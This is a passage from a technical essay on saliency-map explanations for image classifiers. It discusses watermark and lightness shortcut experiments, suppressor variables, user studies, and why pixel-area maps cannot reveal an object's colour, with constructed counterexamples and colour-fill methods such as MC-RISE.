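The first row shows that the networks learned the shortcut. They did best when the watermark still indicated a dog and lost 13 points when it no longer did.

Clark and colleagues then computed maps with five methods: deconvolution, integrated gradients, Gradient SHAP (a sampling version of integrated gradients) and two forms of layer-wise relevance propagation. They ignored the sign of each pixel's attribution and divided the average for the watermark by the average for the whole picture. A value of 2 means the average watermark pixel got twice as much attribution as the average pixel in the picture. These are the averages for cat pictures with a watermark.

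| Method | Trained with watermarks mostly on dogs | Trained with half of each class watermarked | Trained without watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 1.38 | 1.36 | 1.82 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.89 | 1.72 | 2.44 |
| Gradient SHAP | 1.87 | 1.70 | 2.38 |
| ε-LRP | 1.97 | 1.76 | 2.32 |
| αβ-LRP | 2.11 | 1.77 | 3.18 |

For the same pictures without the watermark, the values were between 0.99 and 1.24. An edge detector, which doesn't use a network, gave 1.79 with the watermark and 1.07 without it.

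Across all the networks, whether the test picture had a watermark explained 45–67% of the variation in these values, depending on the method. In a comparison of networks trained with the watermark mostly on dogs and networks trained with it on half of each class, the type of training explained only 2–3%. Clark and colleagues conclude that the maps depend mainly on conspicuous structures in the test picture rather than on what the network has learned.

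This is a serious problem for anyone using saliency maps to look for shortcuts. When a map highlights the watermark, the user can't tell which of the three kinds of network produced the map, and the watermark appears brightest in maps from networks trained on images without watermarks.

This result is weaker evidence that the maps are wrong about the networks. A network trained without watermarks may still react to one. The AUROC of these networks fell from 89.8 to 84.7 when most of the dogs in the test images had a watermark, but only to 87.1 when half of each class did. The larger fall suggests that the watermark pushed the score towards "cat". If so, a faithful map of such a network has to mark the watermark. A signed map could also show that the watermark counts for "dog" in one network and against it in another, but the study's measure treats the two cases alike.

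The 2–3% figure also makes the effect of training look smaller than it was, because it is a share of variation that includes the large difference between pictures with and without a watermark. With αβ-LRP, adding the watermark to cat pictures raised its relative importance by 1.10 in the networks that had learned the shortcut and by 0.79 in those trained with half of each class watermarked. This difference is real, but a user with only one network can't make the comparison. Clark and colleagues say that they can't completely dismiss the influence of what a network has learned. They tested only one type of network with default settings, and did not test plain gradients or occlusion.

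They also repeated the experiment with brightness reversed in the data, so that 0 was the brightest value and 1 the darkest. The pictures looked the same and the networks performed about equally well. Yet with Gradient SHAP and ε-LRP, the watermark now lowered the relative importance of its pixels. Integrated gradients showed the same effect for networks trained on images with watermarks, and no visible shift for the others. With deconvolution and αβ-LRP, the watermark still raised the relative importance of its pixels.

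A watermark is equally conspicuous in either encoding, so conspicuousness can't be the whole explanation for three of the five methods. These methods use a reference image of zeros, which is white in the new encoding, so they give bright pixels small shares, as in the earlier examples with a white reference. This part of the problem comes from the choice of reference, which a user can change.

### Clues that help without carrying information

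A network trained with the watermark on half of each class may still classify images better by using it. A translucent watermark brightens the fur underneath, and a network that detects the watermark could subtract the extra brightness. The watermark would then be a suppressor variable, like age in the earlier blood pressure example.

Let y be 1 for a dog and 0 for a cat, and let n be 1 if the picture has a watermark and 0 if not, with each decided by a separate coin toss. The classifier receives two inputs, much like the object and the wall in the earlier example of the dim room:

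x₁ = y + n, the brightness of a patch of fur under the watermark, and

x₂ = n, the brightness of a patch where only the watermark shows.

The classifier x₁ − x₂ always recovers y. No classifier can do this from x₁ alone, because x₁ = 1 could mean a dog without a watermark or a cat with one. So x₂ is necessary, even though it carries no information about y by itself.

All three families of methods mark x₂. The gradient is (1, −1). For a cat with a watermark, both inputs are 1, so gradient times input is also (1, −1). Covering the second patch with black raises the score from 0 to 1, which changes the classification from cat to dog.

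In *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) derived formulas for the output of popular methods on a two-input problem of this kind, with normally distributed data. Most of the methods they studied give the suppressor some importance whenever the two inputs share noise. SHAP, LRP and deep Taylor decomposition also gave suppressors importance in the simulations of *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*.

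These results support some complaints about saliency maps but not others. As in the dim room, one can't read a map as a list of the parts that distinguish the classes. Haufe and colleagues add that changing a suppressor may change a classifier's diagnosis without any change in the patient. A watermark that appears bright on a map also doesn't prove that the network has learned a shortcut. Clark and colleagues warn that "correcting" a network that uses a watermark only to subtract it could reduce accuracy for no benefit.

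The results don't support the complaint that the maps are unfaithful, since the classifier x₁ − x₂ does depend on x₂. Suppressors are also a poor explanation for the watermark experiment as a whole. If they were the main cause, the watermark should be brighter in the maps for networks that had learned to subtract it than for networks that had never seen it, but it was dimmer. It is uncertain how often suppressors matter in practice, and according to *Scrutinizing XAI* this probably varies a lot between applications.

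Two simple checks separate these cases for a watermark. The first is to count how often it appears in each class. It carries information about the class if the rates differ, as with 80% and 20%, but not if both are 50%. The second is to edit the watermark out and rerun the classifier, which shows whether the output depends on it. Both checks require someone to have noticed the watermark, and a map might help with that.

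### Making sure that the classifier uses the clue

A test with a planted clue is fair only if the classifier relies on the clue. If the network ignores it, as one ignored the dogs' collars in the earlier example, a faithful map won't highlight it. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, found this problem in earlier tests. One test assumed that a network trained on images of dogs and birds with telltale backgrounds must be relying on the backgrounds. When Zhou and colleagues trained a network on the same images, it could classify them accurately from the background alone or from the animal alone. They raise a related objection to *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (Yang, 2019), which concludes that some methods are especially prone to marking unimportant features.

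Their solution is to destroy the other evidence:

1. Take photographs of two similar bird species.
2. Reassign the labels by coin toss, so that nothing in the original pictures predicts them.
3. Add the clue to every picture with a positive label and to no others.
4. Train a network. If its accuracy on new pictures is well above 50%, it must be using the clue.

The clue was a watermark, a blur, a change in brightness, a shift in hue or random pixel noise, always confined to a known region. Zhou and colleagues trained 100 networks on images with these clues, and 70 of them reached an accuracy above 95%. They measured the share of each map's total absolute attribution that fell inside the region, and expected it to be nearly all for networks this accurate.

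None of the five methods (plain gradients, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP) consistently came close to a perfect score. SHAP did best, averaging 69% for regions that covered 40% of the picture, where a random map would score 40%. The networks had to rely more on the clue as they became more accurate during training, but only SHAP's scores for watermarks rose consistently. SHAP also did better when watermarks were more visible, although people need the most help finding inconspicuous clues.

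The standard of nearly 100% is strict, especially for gradients, because a network can remain slightly sensitive to uninformative pixels, as in the earlier experiment with random corners. But a map that correctly shows this sensitivity, with most of its brightness outside the clue, does little to help a user find the clue.

Zhou and colleagues also consider pictures without the clue. If a watermark means "positive", its absence means "negative", so a map of an unwatermarked picture should highlight the empty area where the watermark would have been. The maps generally did worse on these pictures. LIME, for example, can cover up a watermark but can't add one to see how the result changes. A user could therefore be misled about the reason for a negative result.

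The paper recommends that, before examining the real classifier, a developer train one that is certain to use a known feature and check that the chosen method marks it. This is sound advice, and the effort is small compared with the harm of trusting a method that fails. The watermark experiment suggests also testing the method on a classifier that is certain *not* to use the feature, to check that the method leaves it unmarked.

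### Suspected and unsuspected clues

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background in one class of hand X-rays, knee X-rays or dog photographs. To test whether a network relied on a clue, they added it to pictures the network had assigned to other classes. If more than 85% of these switched to the clue's class, they counted the network as relying on the clue. They counted a network as sound if, for every clue and class, fewer than 10% switched.

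For the tag, the table uses the similarity index SSIM to show how closely the maps of tagged pictures resembled an ideal map that marks only the tag.

| Method | Hand X-rays, network relies on tag | Hand X-rays, sound network | Dogs, network relies on tag | Dogs, sound network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
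| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

On hand X-rays, the maps matched better when the network relied on the tag. On dog photographs, the difference almost vanished, and for plain gradients it was reversed. This experiment included plain gradients and a check that the sound networks rarely changed their answer when the tag appeared, both of which the later watermark experiment lacked. SSIM is a crude measure because noise anywhere in a map lowers it, but that does not easily explain the false alarms.

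The maps could confirm a suspicion about a visible clue. Adebayo and colleagues explain that this requires choosing pictures that contain the suspected clue and computing the map for the class it is supposed to indicate. None of the four methods was reliable for the blurred background, even when the researchers knew what to look for.

A user who doesn't suspect a clue may look only at pictures that don't contain it. On such pictures, the maps of sound and faulty networks differed for most methods. On hand X-rays, their SSIM was only 0.35 to 0.39 for every method except guided backpropagation. But two networks can give different maps for many reasons, so the difference doesn't identify a tag as the cause. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), however, argues that some kinds of explanation may be effective at detecting unknown clues, and proposes a common scale for comparing them.

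*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* looks for the clue in the training images. Its classifier had learned to tell sheep from cows by a red patch, so it mistook a sheep without the patch for a cow. Grad-CAM could not show the reason, because the patch wasn't in the picture. The paper's method found the training image that most influenced the mistake and marked the patch in it as responsible.

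Planted clues seem to give tests of saliency maps a correct answer to compare with, which such tests usually lack. But a map's average difference from the ideal map can be a misleading score. Suppose a clue covers 2% of a picture, and the ideal map is 1 on the clue and 0 elsewhere. A blank map differs from the ideal by 0.02 on average. A map that is 1 on the clue and a faint 0.05 everywhere else differs by 0.049, so it scores worse, although anyone looking at it would see the clue at once. A method may score worse than a blank map and still be useful, or score better despite finding very little.

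A more basic doubt about using maps to find faults is that a map describes how a classifier treats a picture the user already has. If the collection contains enough pictures with and without the clue, sorting the classifier's mistakes might reveal the fault, and if none of the pictures contains the clue, the maps can't mark it. Adebayo and colleagues also cite a large user study in which maps helped no more than showing people the most similar training images. The horse watermark is a good counterexample, though. Anyone could examine the pictures, but the test results looked fine and people found the watermark only after seeing the maps.

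### What people learn from the maps

An early study of LIME tested whether maps help people spot a shortcut. The researchers chose the training pictures so that the classifier would tell wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. Participants first saw ten predictions and said whether they trusted the classifier. Fewer trusted it after seeing the LIME maps, in which the snow stood out. The maps helped, but the clue was large, easy to name and visible in the pictures, and no separate group gave a second judgment without maps.

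In a harder test by Adebayo and colleagues, 200 participants rated how likely they were to recommend a dog breed classifier on a scale from 1 to 5. Only some received a warning about possible false clues. Without explanations, the median rating for a classifier that relied on such a clue was 4. With SmoothGrad maps it was 3, whether or not people had been warned, while a sound classifier got 4. The maps therefore made people more cautious but did not lead them to reject the faulty classifier. Only participants who had been warned and saw results from TCAV rejected it, with a median rating of 2. TCAV measures how much a class depends on a concept that the user has named in advance.

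*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021), a much larger study with 1,150 participants, found that how much a given method helped people varied widely between three realistic tasks. *Sparks of Explainability* describes experiments of this kind, including one with wolves and huskies. Participants studied five pictures and the classifier's answers, then predicted its answers for seven new ones. One group saw maps while studying, another saw none, and a third saw maps of what attracts the human eye, which contain no information about the classifier. The third group predicted worse than the group without maps. An uninformative map can therefore do harm, and adding heatmaps to a product just in case may leave its users worse off.

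Two user studies from 2026 measure other properties of saliency maps. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision rated whether gradient maps gave them enough information to understand a decision and whether they trusted the result. These ratings measure plausibility, not faithfulness. In the stricter task of *Disentangling Hallucinations* (2026), 200 participants saw photographs with at least two objects and had to work out from the map which object it was meant to explain. This tests whether a map is specific to its target, but someone could do it perfectly without being able to predict any of the classifier's outputs.

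Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, tested whether relevance maps help people predict a network's answers. They asked 64 people with a technical background whether a VGG-16 network would report a cat or a horse in each of 14 pictures. For each picture, participants could study 12 similar ones with the network's answers, and half the participants also saw relevance maps for these examples. Participants who saw the maps were right 60.7% of the time, compared with 55.1% for the others, a barely significant difference (p = 0.045). The maps did not make people more confident, and showing the network's scores had no significant effect.

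Even the higher figure is poor, because a person who answered "yes" every time would have been right 71% of the time. The network reported the animal in ten of the 14 pictures, sometimes wrongly. Participants didn't know this proportion, but the comparison shows how little they had learned about when the network fails. They did well on pictures where it correctly found the animal, but were wrong more often than right where it made a mistake. Examples in which the network had missed an animal helped little, because their maps were usually almost empty.

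The maps had a much clearer effect on what people noticed. Alqaraawi and colleagues asked participants which features the network responded to, and sorted the answers into features a map could mark, such as ears, legs or an outline, and general ones, such as colour, background or image quality. The first kind made up 83.9% of answers from people who had seen maps and 54.6% from those who had not. In pictures of horses, people with maps mentioned legs and tails more often and colour less often. Alqaraawi and colleagues suspect that maps may lead people to overlook properties such as colour and contrast, even when these affect the result, because no particular group of pixels represents them.

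## Why a map of pixel areas cannot state an object's colour

A standard saliency map gives people little reason to think about colour. It has one number for each location, so it can show where the output depends on the image, but not which property there matters. If a map highlights a whole red car, the classifier may be responding to the car's colour, shine, shape or size.

*Explaining in Style* (Lang et al., 2021) argues that heatmaps are useful for finding which objects contributed to a classification, but poor at explaining attributes such as size and colour, which are not confined to one place in the image. One of its examples is eye size in a classifier that separates lions from cheetahs. A heatmap can mark the eyes without showing whether larger eyes would make the classifier favour lion or cheetah.

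A red car's colour is in the car's pixels, so a faithful map of a classifier that uses the colour should mark those pixels. But the map would look the same if another property of those pixels had decided the result.

Small parts of an object raise the same problem. Colin and colleagues point out that marking an animal's ear doesn't show whether the classifier responded to a pointed or round tip, or to a narrow or broad base. The viewer has to supply this information, as *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) 2.0* (2023), a manifesto on open problems in the field, also notes. That is easy if the marked area contains little besides a watermark. Otherwise people have to guess, and *Sparks of Explainability* warns that their guesses may not match what the model uses.

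Colin and colleagues suspect that this gap explains the uneven results of their user study. One of their classifiers told wolves from huskies by the background. After the third round of training, people who had studied Grad-CAM maps correctly predicted 84% of its answers, compared with 63% for people without maps. Another classifier had to tell kit foxes from red foxes, whose distinguishing features are in the same places. None of the six methods tested helped people predict its answers. People with Grad-CAM maps got 54% right, compared with 59% for people without maps.

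Colin and colleagues tested their explanation by measuring how similar the highlighted areas of the two classes looked. Maps were less useful for tasks where these areas looked alike. Neither deletion scores nor the complexity of the maps explained the failure on foxes. The pattern fits their explanation, but it comes from only three tasks, which also differed in other ways.

### Two classifiers with identical maps

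A constructed example shows that the problem remains even if the maps are perfectly accurate. An object fills a region of n pixels and is pure red, so each of its pixels has the red, green and blue values (1, 0, 0). Two classifiers score the region:

C = (1/n) Σ r_i and T = (1/n) Σ max(r_i, g_i, b_i).

C is the region's mean red value. T averages the value of each pixel's brightest channel, whichever channel that is. An ordinary network can compute T because max(r, g) = g + ReLU(r − g).

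| | C | T |
|---|---|---|
| Score of the red object | 1 | 1 |
| Gradient at each object pixel (red, green, blue) | (1/n, 0, 0) | (1/n, 0, 0) |
| Gradient times input at each object pixel | (1/n, 0, 0) | (1/n, 0, 0) |
| Drop from covering one pixel with a grey of brightness v | (1 − v)/n | (1 − v)/n |
| Score after turning the object green | 0 | 1 |

The maps are identical in every channel, but recolouring the object drastically lowers one score and leaves the other unchanged. A user can't tell from any of these maps whether the classifier would still recognise the object if it were green.

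C and T give the same output for every image in which no pixel of the region contains more green or blue than red. An image of the red object still meets this condition after a small change to the object, or after any of the object's pixels are replaced with black, white or grey. Integrated gradients with a grey reference uses only images that meet the condition, as do RISE, LIME and SHAP with grey fills. These methods therefore produce identical maps for C and T, however many masks or steps they use.

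More natural fills may happen to reveal a difference between C and T. Suppose the object stands on a lawn with pixel values (0.2, 0.6, 0.1), and an inpainting model fills the object's region with grass. C's score falls by 0.8 and T's by 0.4. But each map still shows a single evenly coloured patch, so someone with only one map can't tell whether the classifier needs red.

### Size, uniformity and the median colour

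Colour has a value at every pixel, but other whole-object properties exist only in the relations between many pixels, and saliency maps reflect them even less predictably.

Two classifiers can have the same saliency map even though only one of them scores a larger object higher. In a greyscale image, a white object of 100 pixels stands on a black background. One classifier adds up the brightness of the whole image and divides by 100. The other averages the brightness over the 100 pixels that the object initially fills. Both scores are 1, and for both classifiers, gradient times input and black occlusion give 0.01 to each object pixel and nothing to the background. If the object grows to 200 pixels, the first score doubles and the second stays at 1.

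The plain gradient does distinguish these two classifiers. For the first, it is 0.01 at every pixel, including the background, because brightening any pixel adds to the total. But the resulting heatmap is a single shade, and few people would conclude from it that the classifier measures size.

For uniformity, let the score be

U = 1 − (variance of red + variance of green + variance of blue),

with each variance taken over the object's pixels. The pure red object is perfectly uniform and scores 1. Its gradient is zero at every pixel, because the derivative of a variance is proportional to how far a pixel is from the mean. Integrated gradients with a black reference is blank too. The object is uniform at every step on the way from black to red, so the score never changes.

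Occlusion does respond to uniformity, but the drop in U does not keep growing with the area covered. Covering a tenth of the object with black lowers U by 0.09, and covering half lowers it by 0.25. Covering all of it leaves U unchanged, since a black object is as uniform as a red one. An occlusion map made with small squares would mark the whole object evenly, much as it would for C or T.

A property can depend on all of an object's pixels together without depending on any single pixel, as a median can. Suppose an object has 101 pixels, of which 60 have a red value of 0.9 and 41 have 0.2, and the classifier's score is the median red value. The median is 0.9, and changing any one pixel by any amount doesn't alter it, so the gradient is zero everywhere and covering pixels one at a time has no effect. The median falls to 0.2 only when black covers at least ten of the 60 brighter pixels.

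In a real photograph, the red values would rarely be exactly equal. If all 101 were different, the gradient would be 1 at the pixel with the median value and 0 at the other 100. The map would mark only that pixel, and a viewer might reasonably look for something special there.

### Keeping the colour channels apart

The standard gradient map loses information when it merges a pixel's three derivatives into one unsigned number. Three signed maps, one for each channel, would preserve more.

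Signed channel maps distinguish some classifiers. A classifier that averages all three channels has the gradient (1/3n, 1/3n, 1/3n) at each pixel, whereas C has (1/n, 0, 0). A classifier that scores red minus green has (1/n, −1/n, 0), which shows that more red and less green would raise its score. *Explaining in Style* objects that heatmaps can show where to change an image but not how. This is true of the standard gradient map, but too strong for signed channel maps, which give a direction of change for every pixel.

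*Interpretable and Fine-Grained Visual Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) presents FGVis, a method that applies the preservation game described earlier in a form that can also show which colour channels matter. On a VGG-16 network, yellow dominated the explanations of school buses, while those of minivans focused on edges and did not consistently preserve the colour. The paper describes this as a first indication that colour matters for school buses.

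It then tested the idea by rearranging the colour channels of whole photographs, which turns yellow into magenta or cyan. On average, 83.3% of the 21 minivans that the network had classified correctly kept their class, compared with only 8.3% of the 42 school buses. The swap also recoloured the road and the sky, but it did so in the minivan photographs too, so the general strangeness of the pictures doesn't explain the difference. The samples are small, but the difference is very large. As with the horse watermark, editing the image provided the stronger evidence.

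Channel maps can't separate C from T, however, because the gradients of C and T match in all three channels. Covering the channels separately doesn't help either. Replacing any combination of the object's channel values with a grey value v leaves red at v or above, and green and blue at v or below. Red is still the brightest channel, so the two scores remain equal.

The values for individual channels also depend on how the computer encodes colour. Suppose it stores the total s = r + g + b in place of r, and keeps g and b. The picture and the classifier's outputs stay the same, and the red object's pixels are still (1, 0, 0), though the first number is now total intensity. C becomes the mean of s − g − b, and its gradient changes from (1/n, 0, 0) to (1/n, −1/n, −1/n). Green previously had no influence but now counts against the class, because raising g while holding s and b fixed lowers the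 amount of red. Gradient times input is still (1/n, 0, 0), but it now assigns the whole score to total intensity instead of red.

Both descriptions are correct. A derivative for one channel describes what happens when that channel changes and the others stay fixed, so its meaning depends on which other channels are used. No choice of coordinates can distinguish C from T, because they are the same function for all images close to the red object.

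Multiplying by the input also causes problems in the HLS system, which matches how people describe colour by storing hue, lightness and saturation. Hue is an angle on a colour circle, and pure red has the angle 0. Any method that multiplies by the input therefore gives the hue of a pure red pixel a share of zero, even if the classifier depends entirely on that hue. A slightly different red with a hue close to the maximum angle could get a large share.

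Researchers can also choose colours to influence the maps. *Clinically Informed Colour Encoding Improves the Localisation and Stability of Explanations* (2026) studies networks that take drawings of heartbeat recordings as input. Colouring the curve according to the signal adds no information, because the colours are calculated from the curve. The paper suggests that coloured curves suit filters trained on natural photographs better than thin black lines do, and give denser gradients. If so, the maps differ because the network computes a different function of the signal, and they may be faithful with either encoding. A colour in such a map is then a feature of the drawing and gives no information about the heart.

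### Covering parts of the image with colour

A better reply is to use coloured fills. The table shows how far each score falls when different fills cover the whole red object.

| Fill | Drop in C | Drop in T |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 1 | 1 |
| Mid-grey | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| White | 0 | 0 |
| Red | 0 | 0 |
| Green | 1 | 0 |
| Blue | 1 | 0 |

The green and blue fills separate the two classifiers. With the green fill alone, the zero for T could mean that T ignores the region, but the black fill rules that out. The white fill shows that C responds to the amount of red light rather than to what people call red, since white contains just as much red light. Several fills together therefore reveal a good deal about colour.

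Hatakeyama and colleagues built MC-RISE on this idea. It covers random cells of a grid, as RISE does, but gives each covered cell one of five colours at random: red, green, blue, white or black. After 8,000 masks, it takes the classifier's average output when a pixel is covered with a given colour and subtracts the average output when that pixel is uncovered.

The result is five maps, in which a negative value means the colour lowers the output. Ordinary occlusion uses the opposite sign convention. For C, the object's area would have negative values on the green, blue and black maps and zero on the other two. For T, it would have negative values only on the black map.

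Hatakeyama and colleagues also give rules for reading the maps. If all five values at a pixel are close to zero, the pixel is irrelevant. If all five are negative, the texture or shape there matters, but the overall colour doesn't. A positive value for one colour suggests that the colour is evidence for the class and is missing from the image. If one value is close to zero and others are not, the classifier treats that colour like the original one.

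On traffic signs, the maps often differed depending on the fill colour. For one sign with a white arrow on a bluish background, covering the arrow with any of the fill colours lowered the output, while covering the outer part with green or blue raised it. Hatakeyama and colleagues conclude that the network used the arrow's shape and the bluish colour around it. LIME and RISE could not reveal this difference between the use of shape and the use of colour.

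The maps were tested with a version of the deletion score that removes each pixel by painting it the colour that is most damaging according to MC-RISE. Lower scores are better.

| Images and network | LIME | RISE | MC-RISE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs, VGG-16 | 0.132 | 0.066 | 0.027 |
| Traffic signs, ResNet-50 | 0.129 | 0.063 | 0.020 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 0.115 | 0.105 | 0.098 |

The large advantage on traffic signs is consistent with colour mattering most there. But the test uses the same fills as the method and chooses among them using the method's own maps, so it is even more circular than ordinary deletion scores. It is good evidence that MC-RISE finds damaging combinations of place and colour, but weaker evidence that the classifier normally relies on those colours.

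On ImageNet, many of the maps hardly differed between colours. Hatakeyama and colleagues take this as a sign that the network depended more on detailed texture. That may be right, but flat squares of any colour also hide detail and add sharp edges. Jain and colleagues found that changing the fill colour did little to reduce the bias from such squares. The similarity between the five maps may therefore partly reflect how the network responds to a damaged photograph.

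The method can also test only the colours on its palette. In one example, a network mistook a "priority road" sign for "no vehicles". A red fill at the centre strongly raised the output for "priority road", so Hatakeyama and colleagues suggest that the mistake came from a lack of red there, possibly because of overexposure. But a German priority road sign is a yellow diamond with a white border and contains no red. The five fills did not include yellow, so red may only have raised the output more than the other four did. More colours would reduce this problem but make each estimate noisier. With five colours and 8,000 masks, each colour covers a given pixel only about 800 times.

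Even a complete palette would leave another problem, because each fill covers only a patch of the object. The uniformity classifier U gives an entirely green object the full score of 1. Covering a tenth of a red object with green lowers U by 0.18, while covering the same area with red has no effect. Under the reading rules, U therefore appears to depend on the object being red. But the green patch changes the colour and breaks the uniformity at the same time, and only recolouring the whole object would separate the two effects.

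Yarici, Kokilepersaud and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Representation Learning with Perceptual Components*, try to remove one property at a time. To measure the importance of colour, they replace random areas of an image with greyscale copies, which keep the outlines and much of the texture. They make a shape map by masking an edge drawing, and a texture map by blurring a greyscale image away from its edges. They measure the change in the network's internal representation rather than in a class score, because they want to explain networks that train without labels.

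In one photograph of a lizard, the head stood out on the overall map and the shape map, but not on the colour or texture maps. Yarici and colleagues infer that the head mattered mostly because of its shape. An ordinary heatmap could not support that inference. However, the shape map describes how the network represents edge drawings, which may differ from how it uses edges in a photograph.

Yarici and colleagues also calculated how well each property's map agreed with the overall map. For a network trained with labels, the agreement was 0.414 for colour and 0.350 for shape. For SimCLR, which trains without labels on altered copies of images, it was 0.309 for colour and 0.557 for shape. They attribute the lower value for colour to SimCLR's random colour changes during training. This is plausible, but VICReg and Barlow Twins also train on altered copies, and their colour values (0.489 and 0.470)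 were higher than the labelled network's. The comparison therefore doesn't clearly show that the colour maps track how much a network relies on colour.

A greyscale copy is still a grey fill. A common conversion turns pure red into a grey of about 0.3, which lowers both C and T by 0.7. Colour would then look equally important for both classifiers, although T gives the same score to red, green and blue objects.

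### A network that relied on lightness

Alqaraawi and colleagues recommend relating saliency maps to general properties of the image, such as its overall brightness or contrast. If lightness has its own channel, one could add up the attributions in that channel and calculate their share of the total. Clark and colleagues tested whether such a sum reflects a network's training.

They took 15,000 photographs of animals and 15,000 of vehicles, converted them to HLS and trained small convolutional networks on the three channels. In the baseline collection, all the images had a similar spread of lightness. In the confounded collection, they darkened half of the animals and lightened half of the vehicles, so lightness became a clue to the class. In the balanced collection, they darkened a quarter of each class and lightened another quarter, so lightness gave no clue. The table gives the average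 AUROC in percent.

| Training images | Tested on confounded images | Tested on balanced images | Tested on baseline images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded | 96.8 | 64.3 | 87.0 |
| Balanced | 89.2 | 89.1 | 89.6 |
| Baseline | 87.5 | 87.7 | 89.8 |

The networks in the first row clearly relied on lightness. They did very well when it indicated the class and lost more than 32 points when it did not. The other networks performed about equally well on all three collections.

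Clark and colleagues then computed maps with the same five methods as in their watermark experiment. They divided the total attribution of the lightness channel, ignoring signs, by the average total of the three channels. This ratio is 1 when lightness gets an equal share of the attribution and 3 when it gets all of it. If the ratio reflected what the networks had learned, it should have been clearly higher for the confounded networks.

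With four of the five methods, the values depended much more on the lightness of the test image than on whether the network had learned to use lightness. Lightened images had higher values than baseline images, and darkened images had lower ones, for both kinds of network. Training had some effect, since the gap between dark and light images was wider for the confounded networks, especially with αβ-LRP.

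Suppose, for example, that a linear classifier gives hue, lightness and saturation equal weights of 1, and that hue and saturation are both 0.5. Gradient times input then gives the lightness channel a value of 3L/(L + 1), where L is the image's lightness. A second classifier gives lightness a weight of 2.

| Image | Lightness | Weight of 1 | Weight of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darkened | 1/3 | 0.75 | 1.2 |
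| Baseline | 1/2 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Lightened | 2/3 | 1.2 | 1.71 |

For the same classifier, lightness has a higher importance value in a lighter picture because a larger input contributes more to the score. A light image on the first classifier and a dark image on the second both have a value of 1.2, although the second classifier is twice as sensitive to lightness. These values correctly measure how much lightness contributes to the score, but not how sensitive each classifier is to it.

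All four methods use the size of the input in some way, which probably explains much of the result. Clark and colleagues conclude more broadly that low-level properties of the test image dominate the maps, largely regardless of the model. Their experiment supports this for the methods and settings they used, but they did not test coloured fills or plain gradients, which don't multiply by the input.

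Deconvolution, which doesn't multiply by the input either, was a partial exception. For the balanced and baseline networks, its values did not noticeably depend on how light the image was. For the confounded networks, they were slightly higher for darkened and lightened images, where lightness was informative. This is the desired pattern, but the effect was small, and deconvolution had also marked the watermark most strongly in networks trained on images without watermarks, so this result is not enough reason to trust it with colour in general.

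### What a gradient still contains

Gradients do contain information about whole-object properties. The full gradient, with its signs and channels, can be used to predict the effect of any sufficiently small change to the image, including a change to every pixel of an object at once. To make the prediction, one multiplies each derivative by the planned change in its channel and adds the results.

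Suppose every pixel of the red object becomes slightly greener, changing from (1, 0, 0) to (1 − ε, ε, 0). The gradient correctly predicts that C and T will each fall by ε. If the recolouring continues, with t running from 0 for red to 1 for green, C equals 1 − t throughout. T equals max(1 − t, t), so it falls to 0.5 halfway and then rises back to 1. The two classifiers respond identically during the first half of the change, and a gradient at the red object describes only the start of that change.

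One limit comes from the form of the map. The answer to a question about the object's colour is a sum, a single number for one planned change, and a map that spreads the parts of that sum over the pixels does not show which change they refer to. A caption such as "effect of painting this area green" partly fixes this, but the colour information comes from the caption, and the user had to think of testing green.

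The other limit, which a caption can't fix, comes from the changes that a method tries. If two classifiers agree on every image a method uses and on small variations of those images, the method can't tell them apart by their outputs or gradients. Grey fills never distinguish C from T, while coloured patches do. But coloured patches can make a classifier that measures uniformity look like one that requires red, and patches that are too small don't change the median colour. Distinguishing these cases requires an image in which the whole object changes colour and nothing else changes.

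## Explanations that change or name the property itself

Recolouring a whole object and running the classifier again tests directly whether the object's colour matters. *The Confusion is Real* (2026) describes a small test on a ResNet-50 that often confused maples with oaks. Photographs tend to show maples in autumn colours and oaks in green. When three yellow, orange or red maples were recoloured green in an image editor, the network classified two as oaks and the third as a willow. When five oaks were recoloured, it classified two as maples and gave "maple" a higher probability for the other three. The sample is too small to estimate how often this happens, but the edits shifted predictions in both directions, which makes a coincidence less likely.

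On a larger collection, the test has four steps:

1. Outline the object in each photograph.
2. Change the hue of the pixels inside the outline.
3. Run the classifier on both versions and subtract the new class score from the old one.
4. Average the differences over all the photographs.

*Pixels Versus Priors* (2025) automates the first two steps for 575 pictures of objects, using a segmentation program to find the outline. It also has 877 pictures of two objects, edited so that the one that is usually smaller is larger. The paper uses them on vision-language models, which answer questions about images, but the same edits would work for classifiers.

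A positive average means that the original colour supported the class more than the new one did. Effects in opposite directions can cancel out, as they can when shares are averaged over several references, so the share of photographs that change class is also worth reporting.

Changing only the colour is difficult because brightness can be measured in more than one way. *Pixels Versus Priors* keeps brightness fixed in the HSV system, where brightness is the value of a pixel's strongest channel. Pure red, (1, 0, 0), and pure green, (0, 1, 0), both have a brightness of 1. But Singh, Bay and Mirabile (2020), in *Assessing The Importance Of Colours For CNNs In Object Recognition*, use a common greyscale formula, 0.29r + 0.587g + 0.114b, which gives 0.29 for the red and 0.587 for the green. A classifier that used only this grey value would still respond to a change from red to green. Darkening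 the green to (0, 0.494, 0) matches the red's grey value but roughly halves the HSV brightness, and no green matches pure red on both measures.

A control image with a pink object helps test whether the classifier responded to hue or to grey value. The pink (1, 0.42, 0.42) has a red hue, but nearly the same grey value as pure green and the same HSV brightness. If the classifier treats the pink object like the green one, it probably responded to the grey value. If it accepts pink and rejects green, hue is the better explanation.

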